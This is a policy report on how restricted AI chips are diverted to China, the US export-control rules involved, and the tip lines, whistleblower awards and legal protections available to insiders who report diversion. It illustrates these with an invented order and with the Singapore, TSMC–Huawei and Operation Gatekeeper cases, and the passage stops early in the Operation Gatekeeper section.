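# Reporting suspicious purchases of AI chips and computing power: tip lines, whistleblower rewards and legal protection

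## How AI chips are diverted and who could report it

AI chips are the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Most come from Nvidia, an American company, and buyers usually get them in servers that hold eight chips each. Since October 2022, the United States has tightly restricted where the most powerful chips may go, mainly to keep them out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Buyers shut out by the rules have turned to front companies and resellers in other countries. Moving controlled goods to a forbidden buyer, place or use is called diversion. Diversion is hard to carry out without involving people who have no part in the scheme, such as sales staff, freight agents, bank clerks and technicians. Governments have several ways to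 encourage these people to report what they know, some of which offer money.

*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note from the research firm Rhodium Group, describes two camps in the dispute over whether the controls are wise. One holds that the US lead in computing power will matter only for a limited time, and that the US should defend it. The other, prominently represented by Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang, expects tighter controls to speed up the development of China's own chip industry. The note argues that either policy, strict or lenient, first requires ending smuggling and the unregulated rental of chips abroad.

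### What the controls forbid

Under US export law, a seller must apply to BIS for a licence to send a controlled chip to a listed destination. The rules state whether BIS reviews the application with a presumption of approval, with a presumption of denial, or case by case. The licence requirement also covers resales abroad. A reseller in Kuala Lumpur needs a US licence to pass a controlled server on to Hong Kong, even if no American takes part in the sale.

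Until November 2026, sellers needed a licence to export AI chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They needed one for every country if the buyer had its head office or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another member of "Country Group D:5", the places under a US arms embargo. Exports to organisations on BIS's Entity List also need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. A Chinese company could still rent time on restricted chips in a Malaysian data centre without the chips going anywhere the rules prohibited.

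A rule in force since 19 November 2026 addresses that gap. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, summarises it. A seller now needs a licence for chips bound for a data centre anywhere in the world if the seller knows that the centre provides companies from D:5 countries or Macau with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). TPP is BIS's measure of a chip's power, and the limit applies to the total across all the chips. It equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the destinations that need a licence, because BIS sees a raised risk of diversion there. Buyers in those five countries with a US head office or parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly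 reports.

Most direct sales of AI chips to China remain blocked. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes it will deny export licenses for the D:5 countries, except for certain lower-performance chips going to China and Macau, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. In January 2026, the BIS *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved those chips, including Nvidia's H200, to case-by-case review. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers receive of the same product, the buyer must screen who uses the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory must examine every shipment before it leaves the United States.

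Much depends on what a seller "knows", and lawyers read the November rule slightly differently on this point. Holland & Knight, like Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), reads the rule to mean that BIS will presume guilty knowledge if a foreign data centre cannot or will not give information about its customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) treats the same failure as a red flag that the exporter must resolve before going ahead. On both readings, a seller can no longer protect itself by not asking. If the data centre takes on restricted customers above the limit after the sale, it needs BIS's authorisation at that point.

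### From order to onward shipment

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a fairly standard routine that begins with a front company. The Chinese buyer, or a broker acting for it, registers a firm in a third country, generally in East or Southeast Asia, and gives it a website and a local email address. This costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days, but investigators may need years to show what the firm is for.

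The front company then orders servers from a manufacturer or distributor and falsely names itself or a plausible local business as the end user. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, another law firm's review, describes US prosecutors' allegations of fake contracts with buyers in Malaysia and Thailand, and of freight forwarders listed as the final customer. The goods travel openly to the transit country. There the broker may rent data-centre space for a few weeks so that anyone who checks finds the servers at the location listed in the paperwork.

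Smugglers then relabel the chips and ship them onward. In one US case, the defendants put an invented brand on the chips and declared them as "adapters"; Chinese sellers have told journalists of shipments marked as tea or toys. The last leg often runs through Hong Kong and across the border to Shenzhen. Transit countries may regulate these exports themselves. Malaysia, for example, has required 30 days' notice of them since July 2025, according to The Japan Times' *Malaysia controls AI chip exports as U.S. targets China smuggling* (2025).

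Renting remote access to chips achieves much the same result without smuggling. BIS now treats remote access as a diversion route in its own right, according to the interpretation in Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

### How many chips get through

Nobody has counted the AI chips diverted to China. Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for 2024 is around 140,000, within a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They modelled two routes into China using a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and collects the results.

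The first route consists of many small sellers. About 70 vendors in China were openly advertising restricted Nvidia chips in mid-2024, and reporters at The Wall Street Journal verified 25 of them. The model uses a range of 38 to 150 vendors, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month. These ranges are so wide that the total could be anywhere from under 8,000 chips a year to 1.8 million, though a simulation seldom produces either extreme. On the second route, real cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia act as fronts, buying large lots directly from server makers and forwarding part of what they buy.

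The main weakness of the estimate is that nearly all its inputs come from press reports. Journalists tend to hear of big orders, which pushes the estimate up, but they may never hear of the most professional smugglers. The paper also reports a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings with an implied stock of about 100,000 chips, though it acknowledges that some listings are probably fake. An earlier forecast by the same authors, from October 2023, gave an even chance of more than 12,500 smuggled chips in 2024 if a concerted effort got under way. The paper says in one passage that the evidence "strongly" suggests at least 100,000 chips and in another that this number is more likely than not, a weaker claim that fits the model better.

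Newer estimates are higher, though they measure different things. In April 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100 chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*. This total covers several years, excludes rented capacity and depends heavily on a guess at how much smuggling goes undetected. In November 2026 the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis put its estimate at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts that to 1.5 to 2.1 million chips, but SemiAnalysis did not explain its conversion, and the number of chips is lower if the gigawatts include cooling and the rest of the server. Expansión's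 *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) gives a figure of 276,000 chips for 2026, but this is only an assumption by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that smugglers would get 4 percent of US chip companies' planned production.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total computing power available to China, including rented capacity, at roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's central estimate for diverted chips would be a little under a quarter of that. The diverted total probably reached the hundreds of thousands by the end of 2025, though the top of Epoch's range is about five times the bottom.

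### What BIS tells sellers to look for

In May 2025 BIS issued guidance on how to recognise the diversion of advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's lawyers, who compare it with the cases that prosecutors have since brought, draw out these warning signs:

- The customer has no track record in the business, or came into being shortly after a new control took effect.
- It cannot explain what the chips are for, or who else will have the use of them.
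- The data centre that is supposed to house the servers lacks the power, cooling or floor space for them.
- The route runs through a known transit hub, or the papers name a freight forwarder as the final recipient.
- The money comes from a company that appears nowhere in the order.
- Someone asks for new labels, repacking or unusual storage.

According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, a policy statement from the same month adds a warning sign for the cloud business: a data-centre operator that wants chips to train AI models for a company headquartered in China or another embargoed country. No single sign on the list proves diversion, because honest start-ups are also new and many pay through a parent company.

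### An invented order

Suppose that an eight-week-old company in a Southeast Asian country outside the five that now need a licence orders 500 eight-chip servers, or 4,000 chips. Grunewald and Fist describe a smuggled order of 2,400 H100s that cost $120 million. At that price, this order would cost about $200 million. If the chips are H100s or H200s, their combined processing performance is about 64 million TPP, five times the limit in the November rule. The real buyer is an AI developer in eastern China that plans to bring 380 of the servers home and leave the other 120 where they are, for use over the internet.

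A salesperson at a server maker may meet a customer with a new website, no earlier purchases and a very large budget. She has a signed statement naming the end user, but she also has a commission at stake and doesn't see what happens to the goods after delivery. The buyer, the server maker and Nvidia often negotiate large orders together, so staff at more than one firm may have had the same doubts about the customer.

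The distributor handles the paperwork and delivery, and can notice when the delivery address changes from a data centre to a warehouse, or when a customer doesn't want installation or on-site repairs, which is odd for machines that cost $400,000 each. The distributor may also notice that two new customers gave the same telephone number, but cannot tell who owns either company.

The bank's compliance officer sees $200 million arrive from a Hong Kong trading firm that the sales contract does not mention. The explanation on file is that the money is a loan from an investor. She never sees the servers, and the payment message does not show whether the goods needed a licence.

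The data-centre technician sees the hardware itself. The start-up has rented a hall with power for perhaps 50 servers, but 500 arrive. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so the 4,000 chips alone would need up to 2.8 megawatts, not counting the fans, other processors and cooling. Most of the servers stay unplugged. Visitors come one morning to check serial numbers, and within two weeks a lorry takes 380 servers away. To the technician, this might look like a customer moving to another data centre.

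The freight agent who books the next leg sees a consignment of "adapter modules" bound for Hong Kong that is heavy for its description and insured for a large sum. A different forwarder brought the servers into the country, so the agent has no earlier invoice to check the description against.

The other 120 servers have gone to a better-equipped site, where a cloud provider rents them out. The provider's engineers see one customer use all 960 chips for months to train a large model. The account belongs to a company in a country with no restrictions, but its users log in during Chinese office hours. At about 15 million TPP, the arrangement exceeds the limit if the customer's ultimate parent is Chinese. Establishing that requires ownership records that the provider may never have asked for.

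None of the six can see that the firm behind the payment is also the cloud customer, or that the adapters are the servers from the end-user statement. Grunewald and Fist list what an authority would need to act directly: the exporter's business identity, the legal identities of the people involved and the serial numbers of the devices. Here the salesperson has the exporter's identity, the bank has some of the people's identities and the technician has the serial numbers. The broker who set up the front company knows nearly everything, but he makes his living from the trade and would have to incriminate himself to report it.

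### Why inspection from outside misses much of this

BIS sends officials abroad on end-use checks to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be, but it has few people to send. Grunewald and Fist counted six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. They also cited a report that the agency had two Mandarin speakers in May 2024. About $55 million of its $191 million budget went to enforcement, which covered every kind of controlled good and every country. Grunewald and Fist estimate that chip smugglers can probably spend more than fifteen times as much on their operations as BIS can on enforcing the chip controls.

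Congress has since raised BIS's budget for fiscal year 2026 by 23 percent, to roughly $235 million. The White House had requested $313 million. BIS plans to hire more agents with the money, according to *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that supports a bill on whistleblower rewards. The staff counts above are from 2024 and 2025, and staffing may have increased since then.

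More checks would help only somewhat. A check shows where the servers are on that day, and in a March 2026 case, prosecutors allege that the defendants set up replica servers to fool inspectors. Checks do catch some people, including an exporter charged in August 2025 who had failed a check in Singapore. Inside China, local law and an agreement between the U.S. and Chinese governments reportedly keep BIS from investigating, so it mostly cannot pursue the final buyer.

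Outsiders can also look for diverted chips in trade records. C4ADS, a US research organisation, used these records to trace 50 suspicious shipments of Nvidia chips worth about $13.4 million. Grunewald and Fist's estimate implies that several billion dollars' worth were smuggled in 2024 alone. Their estimate may be too high, which would explain part of the gap. But C4ADS could count only shipments whose papers named the chip, as Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* points out, so it would have missed any that smugglers labelled "adapters".

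Chip companies could in principle see more than BIS does, but servers often pass through several layers of resellers, and until recently the law gave manufacturers little reason to look further down the chain. A company faces criminal penalties under ECRA only for a wilful breach. BIS can impose civil penalties without proof of knowledge, but has reportedly been reluctant to. The November 2026 rule gives manufacturers more reason to look, at least for sales to data centres.

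Insiders could fill part of the gap, though more leads may not help an agency that cannot follow up the ones it has. IAPS argues that insiders' leads take less work because they tend to come with documents and context. That is plausible for a salesperson who has the end-user statement on file, but less so for a freight agent who has only a suspicion about a heavy crate.

### Four kinds of channel

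The simplest option is an open tip line. Anyone may send the authority information about a suspected breach, with or without giving their name, and the authority promises nothing in return. This suits the freight agent, who has one odd fact to report and doesn't want to be involved further. The drawback is that the authority must then sort through many reports with little detail.

A reward programme pays whistleblowers, who are individuals and usually insiders, for original information, meaning something the authority did not already have, if the case ends in a penalty. The award is commonly a share of that penalty, and the US securities regulator pays between 10 and 30 percent. On a $200 million order, an award could be worth more than the career an insider risks by reporting, which is the purpose of offering it. The weakness is that penalties can be hard to collect. As IAPS concedes, a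 small reseller abroad may have no assets in the United States and no means to pay a large fine, and without a penalty there is no award.

Whistleblower protection laws forbid employers to retaliate against employees who report, whether by dismissal, demotion, harassment or other punishment, and give employees a remedy if employers do so anyway. The salesperson and the technician stand to gain the most from these laws. But protection depends on where a person works and for whom, and an American statute may do little for a technician on a local contract in Southeast Asia.

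A duty to report falls on the firm. Banks already have to file confidential suspicious activity reports with the authorities when a transaction looks unlawful. Malaysia's rule of July 2025 requires exporters to tell the government if they have reasonable grounds to suspect misuse of the chips. Such a duty means that a nervous employee doesn't have to decide whether to alert the authorities, but it still relies on that employee telling someone more senior. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip companies' trade body, says some of them have anonymous internal hotlines for this purpose, but it has not named them. Reports to those hotlines go to the company, which decides whether to tell BIS.

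## The US Commerce Department's tip line

An insider who would rather not leave that decision to an employer can report to BIS directly. BIS has used the same hotline number, 800-424-2980, and taken tips through its website since at least 2004. People can now submit written tips on its *Confidential Enforcement Lead/Tip Form*. Nothing on the form limits it to Americans, and it covers foreign-made goods that fall under US controls, so the data-centre technician in Southeast Asia could use it as well as the salesperson.

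The sender lists the companies and people involved, can attach up to 100 megabytes of documents or pictures, and must say whether they have already told another agency. They may stay anonymous, but BIS warns that it may then be unable to investigate properly if the tip lacks detail, because agents cannot call the sender with questions. People who give their names can ask BIS to limit who inside the agency sees those names. BIS keeps the names from the public whether or not they ask.

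That promise rests on ECRA's enforcement section, the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, and has exceptions. The Secretary of Commerce may release information if he judges it to be in the national interest. The chair or senior minority member of a responsible congressional committee can ask for it, though the committee must normally keep confidential material to itself. Export enforcement agencies must also share relevant information with one another. These exceptions probably matter less to an insider than two practical risks. Her employer may guess who had access to the documents, and if prosecutors need her as a witness, the defence will learn who she is.

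BIS does not promise senders a reply, a deadline or news of the outcome. It told them in an older version of the form, *Reporting Possible Violations*, that a special agent would telephone in most cases. It now tells them that an agent "may" get in touch if BIS needs to know more.

### From tip to penalty

If the salesperson from the invented order sends BIS the end-user statement a week before the servers leave California, BIS can detain the servers because they are still in the country. BIS (2011) advised people to contact a field office immediately if someone asked them to join a deal that looked unlawful.

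Someone must first decide whether the tip describes a breach of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules BIS enforces. BIS is adding questions to the online form to make this easier, according to its notice *Reporting of Violations of the Export Administration Regulations* (2026). If the tip looks sound, it goes to the special agents of the Office of Export Enforcement, who work from Washington and nine field offices. The agents also need an engineer to determine whether the product required a licence. BIS's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) lists 33 technical staff for this work and about 150 criminal investigators.

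The agents can then subpoena the server maker's records and staff, and a federal court can punish a refusal as contempt. They can also search and seize shipments or set up a company for an undercover operation. They can investigate abroad only as far as applicable law allows, so BIS relies heavily on end-use checks there. It completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after the goods had shipped. BIS officers stationed abroad did about 88 percent of the checks. There were 12 such officers in mid-2025, which works out to roughly 135 checks each a year.

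Once it has the facts, BIS may decide that no action is warranted or send a warning letter. In more serious cases, it drafts a charging letter and tries to settle. If that fails, it files the letter with an administrative law judge. Since June 2022, these letters have been public once filed. BIS can also refer the matter to the Justice Department for criminal prosecution.

Most cases that lead to any action end with a warning letter. In fiscal 2025 BIS issued 455 warning letters and completed 53 administrative enforcement actions, while its investigations led to 65 criminal convictions. The administrative actions brought in $108 million in civil penalties, but $95 million of that came from one company, Cadence Design Systems, which sells chip-design software. The other 52 actions brought in about $13 million combined.

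BIS can add front companies to the Entity List when it can't reach them with a fine. Its Office of Enforcement Analysis identifies suspicious foreign companies for listing, and BIS added 142 names in 2025. A listing warns law-abiding sellers against dealing with the firm in the invented order, but it has less effect on the broker, who can register another company.

Agents also may not have time to pursue the salesperson's tip. In mid-2025 the average agent had 26 cases and 19 leads. Agents in the field averaged 23 cases, compared with 6 to 10 for FBI and Homeland Security agents who do similar work. Kessler (2026), who heads BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that his enforcement staff still had more cases and leads than they could handle. He was defending a request to raise the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, so he had reason to stress the shortage, but the earlier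 caseload figures support his claim. The request includes 290 more agents and 57 posts for generating leads and prosecuting cases, according to *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

### How many tips BIS receives

BIS has not published how many tips it receives or how many cases it opens because of them. The enforcement chapter of its annual report gives figures for warning letters, detentions, seizures and months of imprisonment, but not for tips. The figure of 19 leads per agent does not show how many tips BIS receives, because leads also come from other agencies and from BIS's own analysts.

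US agencies must estimate how much of the public's time their forms take up, and these estimates hint at how many tips BIS expects. In 2023 the estimate for this collection covered only companies reporting their own breaches. BIS's *Voluntary Self-Disclosure of Violations of the EAR* (2023) put these at 180 a year, at ten hours each. In the 2026 notice, which also covers tips, BIS expects 660 responses taking 1,870 hours in total. If companies still send 180 disclosures at ten hours each, that leaves about 480 tips a year at roughly nine minutes each, which is about what a web form should take. This figure is a guess based on a planning estimate, and it may leave out private individuals, since BIS describes the affected public as businesses and other organisations.

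The lack of a real count matters most for the debate over paying whistleblowers. If agents already set good tips aside because they lack time, rewards would mainly add to the backlog, and BIS would do more good by spending the money on agents. If most tips are vague and few come from insiders, rewards might bring in tips that agents can use. Kessler's testimony suggests the first problem, but he did not separate tips from other leads or describe their quality. Outsiders also cannot tell whether tips about AI chips lead to cases more often than other tips, such as those about aircraft parts. Insiders deciding whether to risk reporting cannot judge how likely anyone is to act on what they report.

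### Credit for companies that report themselves or others

The export rules do not require a company to report a breach, so BIS tries to persuade companies to do so, according to Vinson & Elkins' *BIS Streamlines Voluntary Self-Disclosure Requirements*. A voluntary self-disclosure generally cuts the base penalty by at least half, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Era of Export Control and Sanctions Enforcement*. Under a 2022 policy, BIS closes most minor cases within 60 days of the final submission and assigns a field agent and a lawyer to serious ones. The discount does not bind prosecutors. In 2023, a company that had told only its regulator got no credit from the Justice Department's national security lawyers, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ, Commerce and Treasury Issue Advisory on Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policies*.

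A company's disclosure counts as voluntary only if it arrives before the government has learned substantially the same facts from someone else and begun an inquiry. An employee's tip can therefore cause the company to lose its discount. A company that suspects a tip is coming has good reason to disclose first, and perhaps also to identify the employee.

In April 2023 Matthew Axelrod, then the head of export enforcement at BIS, told his staff in a memorandum that if a company found a significant breach and deliberately did not report it, BIS would now count that against the company. A breach is significant if it could harm national security, though lawyers at Wiley complain that the memorandum gives no examples.

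Axelrod also offered companies credit for informing on others. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exporters Under Increasing Pressure to Disclose Violations*, if a company's tip leads to enforcement action against someone else, BIS will treat it as a mitigating factor in any later case against that company, even an unrelated one. Torres (2023), in *BIS to Industry*, traces this credit to "exceptional cooperation", a factor in the existing penalty guidelines that already covered earlier tips about other parties.

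Wiley's lawyers doubt that the credit will be easy to use, because the memorandum does not make clear how BIS will track and grant it. Years may pass between the tip and the company's own case. By then the agent who took the tip may have left, and because BIS keeps investigations confidential, the company may never have learned whether its information helped. An anonymous tip presumably earns no credit. The memorandum also does not fix the size of the reduction in advance, so a lawyer cannot tell a client how much credit to expect for a tip.

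They also wonder how aggressively companies will use the policy against competitors. Even without the credit, a distributor that turned down the invented order and watched a rival fill it would have a commercial motive to report the rival, and to exaggerate. The credit does little to encourage false reports, since it depends on enforcement action, but an agent may spend weeks finding out that a report was spiteful.

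Torres leaves open whether companies will respond, but is somewhat encouraged by the success of lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it. The comparison is weak because someone who wins such a suit receives a share of the money, whereas BIS offers a discount on a penalty that the company hopes never to face. A careful company would value that discount very little. It is worth most to companies that expect to be in trouble themselves, which may know a lot about smuggling but also be reluctant to draw attention. An employee gains nothing from the discount, because it goes to the company.

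### Whether BIS can pay for information

BIS can legally pay informers, but it has no award programme. Its 2026 appropriation, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), lets it spend part of its budget on "awards of compensation to informers" but sets no amount for them.

In 1953 the Commerce Department told the government's chief auditor that it could sometimes get vital information about illegal exports only by paying undisclosed informers. In January 1954 the auditor approved a procedure for cash payments as a necessary expense of enforcing the law (GAO, *B-117628*, 1954). BIS now cites two statutes in its budget as authority for such payments. ECRA's enforcement section lets it investigate but doesn't mention awards. The other, a provision dating from 1917 on illegal exports of arms and other articles, allows awards when Congress has specifically provided the funds.

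Neither entitles the salesperson to anything. She cannot apply for a fixed share of a penalty or appeal if BIS pays her nothing, and the tip form does not mention money. In the 2023 memorandum, Axelrod instead pointed whistleblowers to the Treasury's awards, which can cover a related export breach if the Treasury or the Justice Department takes a qualifying action on the same information. In July 2025, Senate appropriators asked the Commerce Department for a plan for a reward and protection programme at BIS, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program, Eyes BIS Budget Increase* (2025). The proposed Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create one by law.

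### What protects an employee who reports

ECRA does not prohibit employers from retaliating against someone who reports an export violation. A US employee has to look for legal protection in laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

| Federal law | What it protects | Gap for an export tip |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Money Laundering Act (31 U.S.C. 5323) | Reports of money laundering or of breaches of laws that the Treasury enforces, including sanctions | BIS, not the Treasury, enforces ECRA; the ban on retaliation excludes insured banks |
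| Federal Deposit Insurance Act (12 U.S.C. 1831j) | Reports by insured banks' staff of any suspected breach of law | The report must go to a banking regulator or the Attorney General |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (18 U.S.C. 1514A) | Reports by staff of listed companies and their contractors about certain frauds and breaches of securities rules | An export breach alone is not on the list |
| Dodd-Frank Act (15 U.S.C. 78u-6) | Reports to the securities regulator about breaches of securities law | A tip to BIS alone does not count |
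| False Claims Act (31 U.S.C. 3730) | Efforts to stop fraud against the government | Smugglers seldom bill the government |
| Contractor laws (10 U.S.C. 4701 and 41 U.S.C. 4712) | Reports by federal contractors' staff of legal breaches related to a federal contract | Most chip sales have no such link |
| Witness retaliation law (18 U.S.C. 1513) | Truthful information given to law enforcement about any federal crime | Only prosecutors can readily use it |

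A person's legal protection therefore depends largely on how she describes what she saw. If the salesperson works for a listed server maker and tells BIS only that the chips are going to China, Sarbanes-Oxley probably does not cover her. It may cover her if she also reports, on reasonable grounds, that managers are hiding the sales from shareholders. The facts could be the same in both cases, but few people consult an employment lawyer before calling a hotline.

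If the bank is an insured American bank, a federal law bars it from punishing its compliance officer for reporting the $200 million payment to the Attorney General. That law does not cover the same report to BIS, the agency that regulates chip exports.

The witness retaliation law comes closest to filling the gap, since it covers wilful export breaches and makes it a crime to interfere with an informant's livelihood in retaliation. But prosecutors must prove the intent to retaliate, and courts have generally not let a dismissed employee sue under it for her job or lost pay. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act shields people who give trade secrets to officials in confidence solely to report a suspected breach of the law. It would help the salesperson if her employer sued her for sending the customer file to BIS. If her employer dismissed her, the act would not help, and she would probably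 have to turn to state law. Many states let employees sue over a dismissal that violates public policy, but they differ on whether reporting a breach of federal law is enough.

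## How known cases of chip smuggling came to light

Employees who doubt that the law would protect them can still report anonymously, and at least one anonymous tip has led to arrests, in Singapore. On 26 February 2025, police and customs officers there raided 22 locations and arrested nine people (Singapore Police Force, *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation*, 2025). The next day, prosecutors charged three men with defrauding server suppliers. Officials said the servers might contain Nvidia chips. Two weeks later, prosecutors told a court that the transactions were worth $390 million (Reuters, *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions*, 2025).

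### An anonymous tip in Singapore

At a media conference on 3 March 2025, K Shanmugam, Singapore's minister for home affairs and law, said that the tip had not come from any government and that the United States had not asked Singapore to act (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). He did not say who had sent the tip, when it arrived or what it contained.

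The sender may not have been an insider, though IAPS cites the case as evidence that insiders are willing to come forward. The tip could also have come from a competitor, an unpaid business partner or someone who had only followed the news. CNA's *2 men charged with fraud over alleged movement of Nvidia chips* points out that the raids came after media reports that intermediaries in Singapore were moving Nvidia chips to China. The industry had suspicions too. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) cites a December 2024 report that Nvidia had asked Dell and Super Micro Computer, which build servers around its chips, to check that their customers in Southeast Asia still had the machines.

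The Business Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore* instead reports that the case came to light after a US investigation into whether the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips through countries such as Singapore. Shanmugam said Singapore's investigation was independent. Both accounts could be true if publicity about DeepSeek prompted someone to write in, but this is also speculation.

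About $250 million of the $390 million concerned Alan Wei, chief executive of Aperia International, and Aaron Woon, its head of sales. The other $140 million concerned Li Ming, who police say controlled the firm Luxuriate Your Life. Prosecutors believed that Wei had received a dividend of at least $10 million and Woon a bonus of at least $1 million, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Up to 1 million bail offered to 3 men charged with fraud*.

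The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) confirms that Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Singapore's prosecutors therefore needed a domestic offence, and chose fraud by false representation under section 424B of the Penal Code, which carries up to 20 years in prison. They must prove that the accused lied to the suppliers about who would use the servers, but not that any chip reached China or even that the servers contained chips under US export controls.

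The authorities have not said where the servers ended up. Dell and Super Micro supplied them to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. Shanmugam said he did not know for certain whether they stayed there, and he asked the American and Malaysian governments for information. In the wider investigation, which also covers the cloud company Megaspeed, the Ministry of Home Affairs says that Super Micro cooperated only to a limited extent and that repeated requests to US authorities brought little help. Malaysian police opened their own inquiry in April 2025. In November 2026 the home minister would not say whether the police had found evidence of diversion, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin*. *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) describes the three men as suspected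 of diverting the servers to China, which goes beyond the charges.

In April 2026, after the first arrests, prosecutors also charged Aperia's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim, as the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026) announced. In July they brought further charges of fraud and money laundering, and charged companies for the first time. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) alleges that between November 2023 and February 2025, Wei, Woon and Lim told Dell, Super Micro and Asus, a Taiwanese manufacturer, that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. Li allegedly told Super Micro that Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them out. Police also say that Wei put about S$38 million of criminal proceeds towards a house worth S$55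 million, and they have barred its sale.

In November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, and two companies where he held senior posts. The companies had bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to Infobae's *Singapur acusa a un quinto implicado en el caso de los servidores* (2026). If the court accepts this, the sales would be strong evidence that Aperia was not the servers' end user. Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* puts the servers' total value at just over $100 million, or about $110,000 each. A server with eight H100s costs roughly $400,000, so many of these servers probably held fewer or cheaper chips. The authorities do not claim that all of them held Nvidia chips.

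Lawyers for Wei and the three Aperia companies told The Straits Times (*Nvidia chips case*) in July that their clients will contest all the charges. They said the transactions had to comply with the rules of several countries at a time of "regulatory flux". Shi and his two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027.

If the allegations are true, Aperia's chief executive, finance chief and head of sales all took part. An employee with doubts about the orders would have had few people to tell, and an internal hotline would have been useless or even harmful. Staff at the companies that bought from Aperia and the freight agents who sent the servers to Malaysia could have known that Aperia was reselling them. The salespeople at Dell, Super Micro and Asus had the end-user statements but may never have learned of the resales.

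The ministry says that police and customs opened the investigation in February 2025, so the arrests came less than four weeks later. By then the alleged fraud had run for about 15 months. The authorities have not said when they received the tip, so they may have had it for part of that time before acting on it.

### TSMC's chips in a Huawei processor

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips to other companies' designs, and US export rules restrict what it may make for Huawei, a Chinese technology company. According to Grunewald, TechInsights, an independent research laboratory, discovered that one of Huawei's Ascend AI processors appeared to have come from TSMC. TechInsights told TSMC, which reported the breach to the US authorities. By then, millions of chips had gone to China.

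Huawei had placed its orders through front companies. IAPS puts the total at more than 2.9 million dies, the pieces of silicon that go into finished processors. That was enough for over a million of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors, far more than Chinese factories could supply at the time. Neither Grunewald nor IAPS gives dates for the shipments, so it is hard to say how much an earlier report would have prevented.

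People at the front companies presumably knew whom they were working for, but they had little reason to tell anyone. At TSMC, sales staff knew how much each customer was ordering, and engineers handled the designs. A salesperson might have wondered why a front company needed so many AI chips, or an engineer might have noticed that a design resembled Huawei's earlier work. This is a guess, and neither account mentions an employee raising a concern.

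Taking the chip apart worked in this case because the question was who had made it. The same method would do little against the smuggling of Nvidia's chips, because their maker is already known and nothing in the silicon of a smuggled H100 would show which distributor had sold it or whose name was on the paperwork. The method is also slow, because the laboratory needs a finished product, and by the time it gets one the manufacturer may have been delivering chips for months.

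Because TechInsights went to TSMC first, the company had a chance to report the breach before the government learned of it elsewhere, and so to earn BIS's discount on penalties for voluntary self-disclosure. Grunewald cites a Reuters report that TSMC could face a penalty of more than $1 billion, and in 2026 IAPS still described the fine as a possibility. Supporters of whistleblower awards often use this sum to show how much an insider might have earned.

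### Operation Gatekeeper

In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of AI chips to mainland China and Hong Kong. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster, citing a plea agreement and two criminal complaints filed in a federal court in Texas, say the network had been operating since 2023.

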